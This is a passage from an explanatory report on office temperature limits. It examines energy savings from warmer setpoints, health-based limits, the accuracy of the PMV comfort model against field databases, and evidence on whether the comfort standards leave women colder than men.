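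Field measurements confirm that the energy saved by raising cooling setpoints varies between buildings. For *Unlocking demand response in commercial buildings* (2023), de Chalendar, McMahon and colleagues adjusted the setpoints of six buildings daily over a summer in a mild Mediterranean climate, collecting 385 building-days of data. Raising the setpoints by 2 °F (1.1 °C) cut the daily cooling load by 13 to 28% in four offices but by only 3 to 4% in two laboratories. Laboratories usually need a lot of fresh air for safety, which probably explains the difference. A rule that covers both would inconvenience people in the laboratories while saving little energy there.

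The best results in the tropics have come from adding fans. Kent and colleagues (2023), in *Energy savings and thermal comfort in a zero energy office building*, had 35 office workers in Singapore alternate for 11 weeks between 24 °C with the fans off and 26.5 °C with them on. The warmer setting used 32% less energy and did not reduce satisfaction. The share of workers who wanted to be warmer, used as the measure of overcooling, dropped from 33% to 9%. Only 7% had been dissatisfied at the start, so this was an easy building for the trial. The university's own account, CITRIS's *Hybrid cooling leads to significant energy savings in tropical office buildings*, gives a 27% saving for later retrofits in more than ten Singapore buildings.

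Occupants were less satisfied at the start of an earlier Singapore trial. *Thermal comfort and self-reported productivity in an office with ceiling fans* (Lipczynska, Schiavon and Graham, 2018) reports that 59% of occupants accepted the conditions at 23 °C and 91% at 26 °C with fans. The trial also tested temperatures up to 28 °C, but occupants were most comfortable at 26 °C. Neither study shows what happens when a government raises the setpoint in offices without fans.

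Some savings need no new limit. In *Effects of Heat Saving Measures on Thermal Comfort in an Office Building*, Goldschmidt, Leger and colleagues (2026) preheated each room in a fifty-person German office for 0 to 90 minutes before its user was due. This used 9 to 51% less heat than conventional control, without a marked drop in reported comfort.

### Lost work

Employers object that people work less well in warm rooms. Olli Seppänen, William Fisk and Quanhong Lei pooled earlier experiments in 2006 and found that performance peaked at about 22 °C and was about 9% lower at 30 °C. The workers in Kent's trial reported no change in alertness or concentration at 26.5 °C, but they had fans and were rating themselves.

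Employers worry about warmer offices because a small loss of output can outweigh the energy savings. In the simulations, raising the temperature from 24.4 to 26.7 °C saves about 9 kWh per square metre a year. At Hoyt and colleagues' figure of 18.6 square metres per person, that is about 170 kWh each, or $25 at 15 cents per kWh. Someone who costs an employer $50,000 for 2,000 hours of work earns $25 in an hour. If the warmer room reduces each person's yearly output by more than one hour's work, the employer loses money, and no trial with 35 people could detect so small an effect. In an office where people are cold, the change could just as easily increase output. The case for a public limit therefore has to rest on the costs to people outside the building, because the owner's electricity bill is too small to decide it.

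### Limits that protect health

Exempting hospitals from energy limits doesn't protect a person with heart disease who works in an ordinary office. Older people sweat less, and some common medicines make it harder for the body to shed heat, so a temperature that is only unpleasant for most people on a floor may be risky for one of them. Energy limits can't prevent this because they restrict the use of equipment rather than the temperature of the room, as a health limit would. A room at 33 °C with its air conditioner off, for example, complies with a ban on cooling below 27 °C.

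The best-known health limit is for cold. The World Health Organization's 2018 housing guidelines give 18 °C as a safe minimum indoor temperature for the general population in temperate and colder climates, and advise that older people, children and the chronically ill may need a higher one. They give no matching maximum because the evidence on indoor heat was much weaker. The minimum is for homes and is not a guide to comfort, since it is two degrees below the normal European winter range. Spain's heating cap of 19 °C, which did not apply to homes, was one degree above this minimum, and a desk beside a cold window could easily be a degree colder than the rest of the room.

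Workplace heat rules generally require employers to act instead of forbidding a temperature. Many use the wet-bulb globe temperature, an index that combines air temperature with humidity, radiant heat and air movement. Since June 2025, Japanese employers have had to prepare for heatstroke wherever people work for more than an hour at a stretch, or four hours a day, at an index of at least 28 °C or an air temperature of at least 31 °C. California requires drinking water and a cool place to rest once an indoor workplace reaches 82 °F (27.8 °C), so an office kept at Japan's Cool Biz target of 28 °C would trigger the California rule. OSHA, the American federal workplace safety agency, recommends but does not require 68 to 76 °F in offices, according to ACHR News. The top of that range is 2 °F below the setting New York's mayor asked for.

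Rules on air-conditioner settings do not cover people who work without cooling. Hindustan Times' *Climate-safe workplaces must extend beyond air-conditioned offices* (2026) argues that safety is a far more urgent concern than comfort in India's workplaces.

The case for making a limit unbreakable is much stronger for health than for comfort. Discomfort ends when the room cools down, so it is reasonable to let an office drift slightly past its comfort limit to avoid a very expensive hour. Restoring the temperature does not undo illness or death, and the person harmed gets little or none of the money saved. A controller that may break a health limit to save money will also tend to do so at the worst time, because electricity often costs most during a cold snap or a heatwave.

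Scoring by kelvin-hours can understate the danger of short periods of severe cold. With a minimum of 18 °C, one eight-hour night at 12 °C scores 48 K h, the same as two full days at 17 °C, although the night is surely more dangerous for a frail tenant. A health limit therefore needs to restrict how cold any single hour can be, as well as the total kelvin-hours.

The health risk rises gradually as a flat cools past the WHO's 18 °C minimum, so 17.9 °C is hardly more dangerous than 18.1 °C. A hard limit is justified because the harm is severe, and an engineer can add a safety margin of a degree or two without knowing exactly where the danger starts. A software limit can't keep a flat warm if the boiler fails, so the building also needs an alarm and somebody on call to answer it.

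## Does the standard model predict what people feel?

A government can justify a limit on cooling by the harm it prevents outside the building, but comfort standards rest on a prediction of how the people inside will feel. Researchers can check this prediction by asking those people to rate how they feel. The result depends heavily on whether researchers compare the prediction with one person's rating or with the average of many.

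Suppose ten people share an office. Four feel neutral, three slightly warm, two slightly cool and one warm, so their votes average +0.3. If the room's PMV is also +0.3, the model has predicted their average correctly, and Fanger designed it to estimate the average vote of a large group. But +0.3 rounds to "neutral", and only four of the ten voted "neutral".

Even a perfect model of a group's average vote would predict individual votes poorly. Near neutral, Fanger's PPD curve fits a spread of votes with a standard deviation of about 0.77 points. At that spread, only about 48% of people would vote "neutral" in a room whose average vote was exactly zero, and a typical vote would be about 0.6 points from the average. A model's accuracy and average error on individual votes should therefore be compared with 48% and 0.6 points, not with 100% and zero.

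Individual accuracy still matters in practice. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) notes that engineers also use PMV to predict the comfort of one person in a private office.

### Errors that cancel out

Humphreys and Nicol (2002), in *The validity of ISO-PMV for predicting comfort votes in every-day thermal environments*, devised a test suited to a model that predicts group responses. They used ASHRAE's first database of field studies, on which the adaptive model was based, and calculated the difference between each person's vote and the PMV for that person's conditions. If the differences came only from individual variation, they would average about zero. Humphreys and Nicol accepted PMV as unbiased if the average was within 0.25 points of zero.

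Across the whole database, PMV had no serious bias. Dividing the data, however, revealed biases linked to each of the model's inputs and to outdoor temperature. In individual buildings, with or without air conditioning, PMV often differed markedly from the actual average vote. If it is half a point too high in one building and half a point too low in another, the errors cancel out in the average, but the managers of both buildings still get a wrong prediction.

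PMV passed the test only where it predicted "neutral". In warmer and cooler conditions it overestimated how warm or cold people felt. De Dear and Brager, using the same database, found that PMV gave almost exactly the right comfort temperature in centrally controlled buildings. Their comparison tests PMV only at neutral, where it works best, which helps to reconcile the two results. Humphreys and Nicol suspected that PMV did better in air-conditioned buildings for a similar reason, since temperatures there are seldom far from neutral.

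### One vote in three

The largest test uses the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II. In *Development of the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II* (2018), Földváry Ličina, Cheung and colleagues gathered raw data from published field studies that surveyed people while measuring their surroundings. They checked each data set against its publication and recalculated every PMV with one program that followed ISO 7730. They collected 81,846 new records from 23 countries and added about 25,600 from the first database.

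About two-thirds of the new records come from offices, and most of the rest from classrooms and homes. Naturally ventilated buildings supplied 38,584 of them and air-conditioned buildings 28,544. Europe and Asia each contributed about 30,000, but Africa only 2,163.

Cheung and colleagues found 56,771 records with both a sensation vote and a PMV. They rounded each to one of the seven points on the scale, and the two matched 34% of the time. Always guessing "neutral" would have been right 41% of the time, because 23,035 of the votes were "neutral". Picking one of the seven points at random would be right 14% of the time, which is too easy a comparison when so many people vote "neutral".

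| Method | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random choice of seven points | 14% |
| PMV | 34% |
| Air temperature, with cut-offs chosen by judgment | 35% |
| Always "neutral" | 41% |
| Air temperature, with cut-offs chosen by machine learning | 43% |

Cheung and colleagues devised the two methods based on air temperature, and present them as evidence that a model with one input can do better than a model with six. The machine-learning version predicts "neutral" for any temperature from 18 to 30 °C, so it hardly differs from guessing "neutral" every time.

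PMV's average error was 1.02 points, about the distance from "neutral" to "slightly warm". The constant guess did better on this measure too, with an average error of about 0.89 points on the rounded votes. PMV did worst when it predicted cold. Only 7% of its "cold" predictions and 11% of its "cool" ones were correct, and in those conditions more than half of the people felt neutral or warmer.

Accuracy is a poor way to choose a model for a controller, though. A program that always assumed people felt neutral would never switch on the cooling. A controller needs to know how much people's votes change when it changes the room, and Cheung and colleagues' group averages are more informative about that. They sorted the votes by the sensation PMV predicted, averaged the votes in each category, and fitted a line:

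average vote = 0.41 × PMV + 0.16

If PMV correctly predicted a group's average vote, the line would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Instead, the average vote rose by only 0.41 for each one-point rise in PMV. Where PMV predicts "warm" (+2), the line gives an average of about +1, or "slightly warm". Where it predicts "cool" (−2), the average is about −0.7. The result is much like applying Fanger and Toftum's expectancy factor everywhere, although Cheung and colleagues say the factor was proposed for the tropics, which supplied only 19% of the data.

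PPD was no more accurate when Cheung and colleagues calculated it from PMV. When PMV was neutral, about a quarter of people called the conditions unacceptable, although the PPD formula predicts that 5% would be dissatisfied. When PMV was cool or cold, nearly three-quarters accepted the conditions, although the formula predicts that most would be dissatisfied. Finding conditions acceptable is different from being satisfied with them, which may explain part of the mismatch. But when the researchers used people's actual votes in place of PMV, the formula's predictions were within eight percentage points of the observed figures from "slightly cool" to "slightly warm". Most of the error therefore comes from predicting the sensation, not from converting it into dissatisfaction.

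### The ISO and ASHRAE versions

The ISO and ASHRAE versions of PMV can give different results for the same room. Tartarini and Schiavon (2025) compared them on Database II in *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models* and found that each predicted occupants' votes correctly about a third of the time. The median error was 0.41 points for the ISO version and 0.37 for ASHRAE's. At air speeds of 0.2 metres per second or more, the ISO version was slightly better, at 0.29 against 0.34. They recommend the ISO version because it is simpler and no less accurate. An engineer's choice between the two affects whether a room passes an inspection much more than how well the result describes the occupants.

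When either version predicted "cold", "warm" or "hot", it was right 5% of the time or less. Cheung and colleagues had found that predictions of "hot" were right 32% of the time, so the result at the extremes probably depends on which records the analysts keep. Tartarini and Schiavon conclude that engineers should use PMV only between −0.5 and +0.5, to judge whether a large group is likely to feel neutral. They say that outside that range it shows whether people feel warmer or cooler than neutral, but not by how much.

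They also tested the usual rule that people who feel slightly warm or slightly cool are satisfied. In the database, 68% of those who felt slightly warm wanted to be cooler, and 54% of those who felt slightly cool wanted to be warmer. They recommend asking people about preference instead, because the answer shows whether a control system should change anything.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the comparison. Tartarini and Schiavon tested the 2005 edition of ISO 7730, but the 2025 edition still relies on predicted mean vote (PMV).

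### How well the defences hold up

Cheung and colleagues' averages largely address an objection that defenders of PMV can raise, which is that these tests apply a group model to individuals. Differences between people scatter the votes around the line, which lowers the accuracy score, but they don't make the line flatter. With thousands of votes in most categories, these differences should average out, and a good group model would still have a slope near 1.

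The averages do not show how far PMV would be from the average vote on any particular floor, because each category combines people from different buildings and countries. They were grouped only because the model gave them about the same PMV, which means it treats their conditions as equivalent. Humphreys and Nicol's results for individual buildings bear more directly on how PMV would perform on a particular floor, and they were not reassuring.

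This defence also implies that engineers should not use PMV to certify a private office, because it treats the model as valid only for large groups. Tartarini and Schiavon point out that neither standard sets a minimum group size. If individual votes have a standard deviation of 0.77 points, the average vote of five people would typically differ from a perfect prediction by about 0.34 points. About one five-person office in seven would have an average outside ±0.5 even if its true PMV were zero.

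Errors in the inputs are a better defence. Field researchers estimate clothing from checklists and activity from tables, and their instruments are imperfect. If a researcher fails to record someone's thick jumper, the calculation may give a PMV of −2 when the person is nearly comfortable. Such errors are concentrated in the extreme categories and pull the average votes there towards neutral. This flattens the line, however many votes are averaged.

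Cheung and colleagues say that they can't separate errors in the inputs from errors in the model. Their published figures imply that PMV in the database has a standard deviation of just under 0.9 points. By a rough calculation, random input errors alone would need a standard deviation of about 0.67 points to reduce a true slope of 1 to 0.41, equivalent to misjudging the temperature by about 2 °C. A 20% error in light summer clothing changes PMV by about 0.2 points, and a 20% error in activity changes it by about 0.3. If instrument errors contribute another 0.3, the three together reduce the slope to about 0.7, so ordinary measurement error could explain about half of the shortfall.

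Systematic errors could explain more. If people slow down in hot rooms, as Fanger and Toftum argued, standard activity tables make PMV too high in those rooms. In *Improving rational thermal comfort prediction by using subpopulation characteristics*, Kramer, Schellen and colleagues (2017) kept the model but recalibrated the metabolic rate, using 1,121 visitor and staff surveys from 35 days at a museum in Amsterdam. This is a reasonable way to improve predictions for one building, but it doesn't show that activity was the source of the error, because a value chosen to fit the survey responses will also compensate for mistakes about clothing, expectations or anything else.

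For automated control, it hardly matters which explanation is right. Cheung and colleagues argue that PMV is of doubtful practical use if trained researchers can't measure its inputs accurately enough in real buildings. A controller with a wall sensor and a fixed value for clothing has far less information than those researchers had.

Defenders can also object to the database. *Investigating current trends in clothing insulation* (2021) says that a large number of records may reduce bias, but may not help when errors come from how researchers collected the data, especially in analyses of small subsets. The sample is also uneven, with one British office project supplying 20,997 records, about a quarter of the new material.

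Cheung and colleagues' results by building type answer part of this objection. PMV was right 35% of the time in air-conditioned buildings, 34% in naturally ventilated ones and 31% in mixed-mode ones. In homes it was right only 25% of the time, perhaps because people there have more ways to make themselves comfortable. If a few unusual studies had caused the poor overall result, PMV should have been much more accurate in at least one of these large groups.

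Air-conditioned offices in temperate climates are the most relevant subset because they are close to the conditions Fanger had in mind. PMV was right 34% of the time there, with a slope of 0.47. Classrooms came closest to the model, with a slope of 0.58 overall and 0.84 in temperate mixed-mode classrooms. Cheung and colleagues suggest this is because students are similar in age to Fanger's subjects and, like people in a climate chamber, can do little about the temperature. They had not tested either explanation, and the 0.84 slope comes from a small subset, so it should be treated with caution.

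### Whether the tightest category makes people happier

If PMV predicts satisfaction, people in category A, where PMV stays within 0.2 of neutral, should be noticeably more satisfied than people in category C, where it may be as far as 0.7 from neutral. Arens, Humphreys and colleagues tested this with three databases of occupant surveys in *Are 'class A' temperature requirements realistic or desirable?* (2010). They reasoned that a narrow temperature range justifies the extra energy it takes to maintain only if occupants prefer it. They found that people in category A were no more satisfied than people in the other categories, and that satisfaction differed little between B and C.

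Li, Parkinson and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on Database II in *A data-driven approach to defining acceptable temperature ranges in buildings*. In category A, 77.7% of people called the conditions acceptable, compared with 77.3% in B and 76.8% in C. Three other measures, based on sensation, preference and comfort votes, also differed by less than one percentage point between A and C.

These figures understate the differences, because each looser category includes everyone in the tighter ones. Using the published sample sizes to separate them gives a slightly better result for the model:

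| PMV's distance from neutral | Satisfied, according to PPD | Called conditions acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 95% | 78% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 92% | 77% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 87% | 75% |

The PPD figures are for the middle of each range. The model predicts that dissatisfaction falls by about seven points, but in the votes it fell by about three. The overall level of dissatisfaction is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues found that about 20% or more of people were dissatisfied at every value of PMV, whichever of the four measures they used. Tightening control from C to A would help a few people at most and leave about one in five dissatisfied.

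The surveys do not prove that precise control has no benefit. Category A is narrower than the uncertainty in PMV, so many of the people counted in it were probably in conditions outside it, and this misclassification would hide a real benefit. The researchers also did not move the same occupants from one category to another.

It is also unclear what range should replace the categories. Li and colleagues first looked for temperatures that at least 80% of people accepted. In offices this gave only 23 to 24 °C, because acceptance was seldom much above 80% at any temperature. Their second method, which they prefer, used the distribution of temperatures at which people had voted "neutral". It gave ranges 7.4 to 12.2 K wide, compared with 2 to 6 K in the standards. But a temperature at which someone felt neutral may have suited that person's clothing and climate, so the wide range doesn't mean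 that one group of office workers would be content across all of it.

### A PMV of 0.5 as an exact boundary

Control researchers commonly count any PMV outside ±0.5 as a violation. *ThermoLLM* (2026), which tests a building controller based on a language model, does this and notes that another study reports fewer violations because it sets the limit at ±0.7. On Cheung and colleagues' line, the average vote is +0.37 at a PMV of 0.5 and +0.45 at 0.7. That difference equals two people in a group of 25 each voting one point higher. If the limit is 0.5 and the room is at 0.7, the controller has to cool it by about 0.6 °C to remove the violation.

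Ranking controllers by PMV can also be misleading. In the simulations for *ThermoLLM*, a rule-based controller had an average PMV of −0.479 in a Chicago January, almost at the cold limit, while the language-model controller averaged −0.005 in June, almost exactly neutral. On Cheung and colleagues' line, these values correspond to average votes of −0.04 and +0.16. The line describes a worldwide average and is weak evidence about Chicago, but it shows that a large difference in PMV can correspond to a small difference in what people feel, and that the PMV closer to neutral can correspond to the vote further from it.

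Besides measurement error, the way simulation software calculates PMV can affect whether a room meets the comfort limit. In *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Predicted Mean Vote (PMV) Distributions Across HVAC Systems*, Hedayati calculated PMV for the same simulated offices in two ways. In offices with radiant heating and cooling, one method gave the higher value in at least 95% of occupied hours. The differences were mostly modest, but the typical PMV in an air-cooled office in Miami was already between about 0.45 and 0.5, so a small shift could change whether an hour counted as comfortable.

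Treating both limits as equally uncomfortable also loses information. In temperate air-conditioned offices, Cheung and colleagues' line has an intercept of 0.45, so when PMV predicted neutral, people felt nearly half a point warmer. The average vote would be about +0.2 at a PMV of −0.5 and about +0.7 at +0.5. An optimizer that holds PMV at +0.5 to save energy would therefore keep such an office at the less comfortable of its two limits. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort*, which reports a small trial of PMV-based control, also found that participants tended to feel warmer than predicted.

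PMV can also overestimate how warm people feel, as it did in the air-conditioned Indian offices that Manu and colleagues surveyed. A controller that enforced the upper limit there would use energy on cooling that few occupants needed. PMV would be +0.5 in both offices, so the operator would have to survey the occupants to know which way to move the limit.

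## Do the limits disadvantage women?

When operators survey their staff, the people who complain of cold are often mostly women. Since 2015 many news reports have blamed the comfort standards for this, while ASHRAE has blamed clothing and badly run buildings. The argument mixes three separate claims:

- The standard model assumes more body heat than women produce.
- Women prefer warmer rooms than men even in the same clothes and at the same work.
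- Working offices leave more women than men cold.

There is strong evidence that more women than men feel cold in working offices. The claim about body heat is partly right but matters less than it seems. When researchers gave men and women the same clothes, the two groups preferred similar temperatures.

### A man's metabolism in the tables

Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt of Maastricht University made the claim about body heat in *Nature Climate Change* in August 2015. They measured the metabolic rates of 16 young women doing sedentary work and compared them with the standard values, which come from an average man. Scientific American described that man as 40 years old and 150 pounds (68 kg). Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt concluded that the standard values may be up to 35% too high for women. Maastricht University's *Energy-efficient buildings by taking into account female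 metabolism* puts it differently, saying that women's metabolic rate is 20 to 35% lower than men's. (A value that is 35% too high means a true rate 26% lower.)

The PMV model uses an estimate of the heat people's bodies produce. If that estimate is too high, the model predicts that people feel warmer than they do, and an engineer who relies on it would set the temperature too low.

The two researchers instead proposed a biophysical model of how heat flows from the body's core through the tissues to the skin, and from the skin through the clothing to the air. In a steady state, the heat lost must equal the heat produced. The body can adjust the insulation of its tissues by narrowing or widening blood vessels, and fat adds to that insulation. Given someone's metabolic rate, build and clothing, the model calculates the air temperatures at which the body can stay in balance.

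People with lower metabolic rates need warmer air, as a rough calculation shows. Light clothing and the layer of air around it have an insulation of about 0.2 m²K/W. Someone who needs to lose 40 W/m² through them therefore needs air about 8 °C cooler than their skin, while someone who needs to lose only 30 W/m² needs air about 6 °C cooler. With skin at 33.5 °C, the first person needs air at about 25.5 °C and the second at about 27.5 °C.

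Being in heat balance is different from being comfortable, though. The biophysical model uses physical constraints to predict the conditions in which a body can balance its heat, while Fanger's model uses a formula fitted to people's votes. Much of the dispute is about whether a wrong metabolic rate still matters after that fitting.

### The reply from the standard's defenders

ASHRAE published a rebuttal on 3 August 2015, the day the paper appeared. Olesen, a former chair of the Standard 55 committee, objected that the Dutch researchers had not measured any men. Without measuring men doing the same work, they couldn't tell whether the tables were wrong only for women or for everyone.

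In *Sex differences in metabolic rate at different activity levels*, Rupp, Piil and colleagues (2023) measured the metabolic rates of men and women in a climate chamber, at rest and while cycling. Women had a lower resting rate, even after adjustment for body surface area, but the difference was not significant at moderate effort. The measured rates were also lower than the standard values.

Men and women differ only slightly in metabolic rate once body size and composition are accounted for. *Lower sedentary metabolic rate in women compared with men* (Ferraro, Lillioja and colleagues, 1992) measured the energy use of 114 men and 121 women in a respiratory chamber. After adjustment for body composition, the men used 124 kcal a day more than the women, about 6 watts, or roughly 0.06 met for a person of average size.

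Olesen argues mainly from how people voted in comfort tests. In the large chamber tests behind the standards, women preferred a room only 0.4 °C warmer than men wearing the same clothes did. In Fanger and Langkilde's later test of 32 men and 32 women, the difference was 0.1 °C. Fanger's comfort equation gives a temperature halfway between the men's and women's averages in the large tests, so on this evidence a workplace with only women would need limits about 0.2 °C higher.

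Fanger fitted his model to the votes of both sexes using the same activity values, so it can predict women's preferences correctly even if the metabolic rate it uses for them is wrong. Correcting the rate for women without refitting the formula makes the prediction worse. If a seated woman in the chamber clothing has a metabolic rate 20% below the standard value, Fanger's equation gives a neutral temperature of nearly 28 °C, about two degrees warmer than the women in the chamber preferred. A developer who adds a "female" metabolic rate to a PMV controller would introduce this error.

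Olesen also gives a physiological reason for the similar preferences. In the smaller test, the women's skin was 0.2 °C cooler than the men's at comfort, and they lost 16.6 grams of moisture per square metre per hour, compared with 19.5 for the men. Olesen says these differences offset the women's somewhat lower metabolism. By a rough calculation, they reduce heat loss by about 3.5 W/m², or 6% of the heat a seated person produces. That is far less than 20 to 35%, so either the women in this test had metabolic rates close to the men's, or the measurements missed something.

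Both sides were therefore partly right. The metabolic tables came from men, and their values are probably too high for most women at a desk, but the votes behind the comfort formula came equally from men and women. The review *Do women feel colder by nature?* (Vellei, Pallubinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes comfort models as based primarily on male responses, which is hard to reconcile with the 488 women in the chamber tests.

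Besides being limited to young subjects and steady conditions, the chamber tests included too few people, 32 men and 32 women, to distinguish a half-degree difference from none. Most importantly, an average preferred temperature doesn't show how unhappy people become when the room is colder than that.

### The same ideal, but more discomfort in the cold

Sami Karjalainen's literature review, which Olesen also cites, supports both sides. Most studies found no significant difference between the temperatures at which men and women felt neutral. But more than half of the laboratory and field studies found women more dissatisfied than men in the same conditions, and very few found the reverse. In a meta-analysis, women's odds of being dissatisfied were 1.74 times men's (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 1.89). If 20% of the men in an office were dissatisfied, that ratio implies that about 30% of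 the women would be.

These findings are consistent if women react more strongly when a room departs from the ideal, as Karjalainen concluded, especially when it is too cool. If both sexes are neutral at 25 °C, and each degree below that lowers men's average vote by 0.3 points and women's by 0.4, the averages at 22 °C are −0.9 and −1.2. With the usual spread of votes, about 22% of the men and 35% of the women would then feel cool enough to count as dissatisfied, compared with the 5% of each that the model predicts at 25 °C. A modest difference in sensitivity can therefore produce an odds ratio of this size in a cold room.

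Vellei and colleagues' meta-analysis also found that women have colder sensations and lower skin temperatures than men in cold environments. But in a controlled experiment published in 2024, Robert Brychta's team at the US National Institutes of Health found no difference between the sexes in self-reported comfort or skin temperature. The team exposed 28 healthy, lean young adults to temperatures from 17 to 31 °C. According to ScienceAlert, participants spent five hours a day in a controlled room, in clothes the researchers supplied.

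The main result was that the temperature below which the body has to produce extra heat to keep its core warm averaged 21.9 °C for women and 22.9 °C for men, so the women could tolerate surroundings a degree colder before this happened. The women produced less heat because they were smaller, but their higher body fat more than made up for it. The two groups overlapped a great deal. Given the reported spread, a randomly chosen woman would have a higher threshold than a randomly chosen man about three times in ten.

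This threshold is not a comfort temperature, because people can feel cold well before their bodies start producing extra heat. The sample was also small, with 16 women and 12 men by Gizmodo's count. Given how much votes vary in comfort tests, a sample of that size could easily have failed to reveal a difference of half a point on the sensation scale. The experiment is good evidence that a lower metabolic rate doesn't necessarily make women colder, but much weaker evidence that women feel no colder than men.

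Field data also suggest that sex has a smaller effect on the neutral temperature than several other factors. *Revisiting individual and group differences in thermal comfort based on ASHRAE database* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had 34,598 usable records that included sex. Local climate had the largest effect, at 3.5 °C. Country, the way the building was heated or cooled, and body build each had effects of more than 1 °C. Wang and colleagues tested one factor at a time, so some of these effects probably overlap.

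Press reports in 2015 gave a much larger sex difference. According to Scientific American, women prefer 77 °F (25 °C) on average and men 71 °F (about 21.7 °C). Fanger's model predicts that office workers will feel neutral at nearly the same two temperatures, 25.2 °C in summer clothes and 22.0 °C in suits. Clothing might therefore explain most of the reported difference.

### Cold-sensitive people of both sexes

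Kingma's later comments put less weight on sex. In National Geographic's *Are women really more sensitive to cold?*, Kingma points to a large overlap between men's and women's ideal temperatures and says that differences in activity and clothing matter more than metabolism. Kingma thinks people with similar metabolic rates will prefer the same environment, whatever their sex or age.

A Danish experiment supports looking at individuals. In *Implications of lower indoor temperatures*, Rupp, Piil and colleagues (2023) recruited men and women who were either sensitive or resilient to cold and confirmed the difference by experiment. After controlling for clothing and other factors that affect heat loss, they found that the cold-sensitive group had an 18% lower resting metabolic rate. They concluded that physiological differences do not seem to make workplace setpoints discriminate between the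 sexes, but that the setpoints may be bad for cold-sensitive people. However, they found a 0.9 °C difference between the sexes in neutral temperature, larger than in the chamber tests, so their data do not rule out a sex difference.

Biswas, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Association of thermal perceptions, metabolic rate, clothing, and local skin temperature*, used a questionnaire to identify cold-sensitive workers in a Tokyo office kept at about 25 °C in summer. Of the 89 workers who took part that summer, 11 of the 17 women and 18 of the 72 men were cold-sensitive. Women were much more likely to be cold-sensitive, but the office had so many more men that a warmer zone reserved for women would have excluded 18 of the 29 cold-sensitive workers.

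The cold-sensitive workers felt colder and wanted more warmth in summer, although their clothing was no lighter than their colleagues'. This finding is partly circular, because one question used to identify them was whether they suffered from cold in air-conditioned rooms. Their metabolic rates were also only estimates, based on age, sex, height and weight. Putting the group averages into the formula gives about 54 W/m² for the cold-sensitive workers and 55 for the others. Both are well below the roughly 70 W/m² that standards assume for desk work, which again suggests that the standard value is too high for men as well.

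ASHRAE's new optional survey question, about whether people usually feel hotter or colder than others, would find these workers without asking their sex.

### Offices that are too cold in summer

The evidence that offices leave more women cold comes mainly from *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort* (Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues, 2021). The paper analysed 38,851 survey responses collected between 2000 and 2019 in 435 US office buildings. Of the respondents, 38% were dissatisfied with the temperature, nearly twice the 20% that ASHRAE's standard is meant to allow.

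Women made up nearly two-thirds of the dissatisfied. Figures from Parkinson and colleagues imply that roughly 44% of women and 30% of men were dissatisfied, which makes women about one and a half times as likely to be dissatisfied. Parkinson and colleagues describe women as 1.8 times as likely, but that is a ratio of odds. The difference is still large, and 30% is a poor result for men too.

Dissatisfied workers were more likely to call their office too cold than too hot, even in summer. Men made only 24% of the complaints about cold in summer. Most dissatisfied workers gave the same answer for both seasons, so many of them were cold all year.

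People also reported that the temperature affected their work. Among women, 42% said it interfered with their work and 31% said it helped. Among men, 44% said it helped and 29%, inferred from the published figures, said it interfered. Direct tests of performance give less clear results. National Geographic describes an experiment by Thomas Chang and Agne Kajackaite in which female students in Germany did better on verbal and maths tasks in warmer rooms, while men did better in cooler ones. The differences were a few percentage points. Schiavon's analysis of 35 studies, including that one, found that output fell significantly only at extreme temperatures.

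The survey's buildings and respondents were partly self-selected, and 45% of the responses came from California. The responses also weren't matched with measured temperatures or clothing, so the analysis can show that women were colder but not how cold the rooms were. The 2009 study of 100 offices that Olesen cites partly fills this gap. It found that the offices were colder on average in summer than in winter, although that doesn't mean every office was overcooled.

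To check the pattern beyond their survey, Parkinson and colleagues collected 16,791 tweets about cold offices from 2010 to 2019. They could infer the writer's sex for 11,247 and attributed 66% of those to women, who made up an estimated 55% of American Twitter users. A woman on Twitter was about 1.6 times as likely as a man to write such a tweet. Tweets by both sexes peaked in January, but only women's rose again in summer. The median tweet by a woman was written on a day 2.2 °C warmer outdoors than the median tweet by a man.

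Because the researchers searched only for words such as "cold" and "freezing", the tweets can't show how many people were too hot. Men and women may also differ in how readily they complain online. When the researchers checked 100 tweets by hand, 85 were about a cold office, and they had probably inferred the writer's sex correctly for 93. Six of the seven errors were women labelled as men, so guessing sex from names probably understated women's share.

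### Clothing or the thermostat

In *Thermal Comfort Mythologies*, ASHRAE denies that Standard 55 favours men and says that preferences differ mainly because of the clothing people choose or have to wear. Olesen likewise argues that women change to lighter clothes in summer while many men stay in suits, so a thermostat set to please the men leaves the women cold. Since the standard assumes light summer clothing, Olesen says, following it would satisfy the women, "but maybe not the men".

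Parkinson and colleagues doubt this, saying there is little evidence that men's and women's summer office clothes differ meaningfully. They argue that explanations based on metabolism or clothing treat women, rather than the building, as the problem. In their survey, both men and women cited an inflexible clothing policy less often than any other reason for discomfort. But custom can keep men in jackets without a written policy, so this finding is stronger evidence against ASHRAE's point about mandates than against its point about choice.

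Both sides say American offices are often too cold, so their disagreement matters less for summer setpoints than it seems. Olesen lists several possible reasons for the cold that do not come from the standard, including cooling the air to remove humidity, equipment that works badly at part load, cheap energy, and a belief that a room has to feel chilly to prove the air conditioning works.

Fanger's model shows how an overcooled room favours people in warmer clothes. At 22.9 °C, the average summer temperature in the 2009 study, it predicts that about 16% of people in light summer clothes and 6% of people in suits will be dissatisfied. At 24.5 °C, the figures are about 6% and 12%. If half the staff wear each kind of clothing, raising the temperature reduces total dissatisfaction only from 11% to 9% and makes the suit wearers less comfortable. If the suit wearers also change into light clothes,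 predicted dissatisfaction falls to about 6% overall. Real dissatisfaction would be higher, but the example shows why an operator should change the setpoint and the dress code together.

### Different faults need different repairs

An operator can't tell what to change from the complaint that "the women are cold" alone. A log of room temperatures and a short clothing survey will usually narrow the possibilities.

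| Fault | What the operator would find | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint too low | The room matches its setpoint, but both are below the recommended summer range | Raise the setpoint |
| Equipment overcools | The room stays colder than its setpoint | Reduce the minimum airflow or supply warmer air |
| Wrong clothing assumption | The room is within range, but lightly dressed people are cold and heavily dressed people are warm | Relax the dress code and correct the clothing value |
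| Model wrong for these occupants | With clothing and activity recorded correctly, the average vote still differs from PMV | Adjust the model to fit the occupants' votes |
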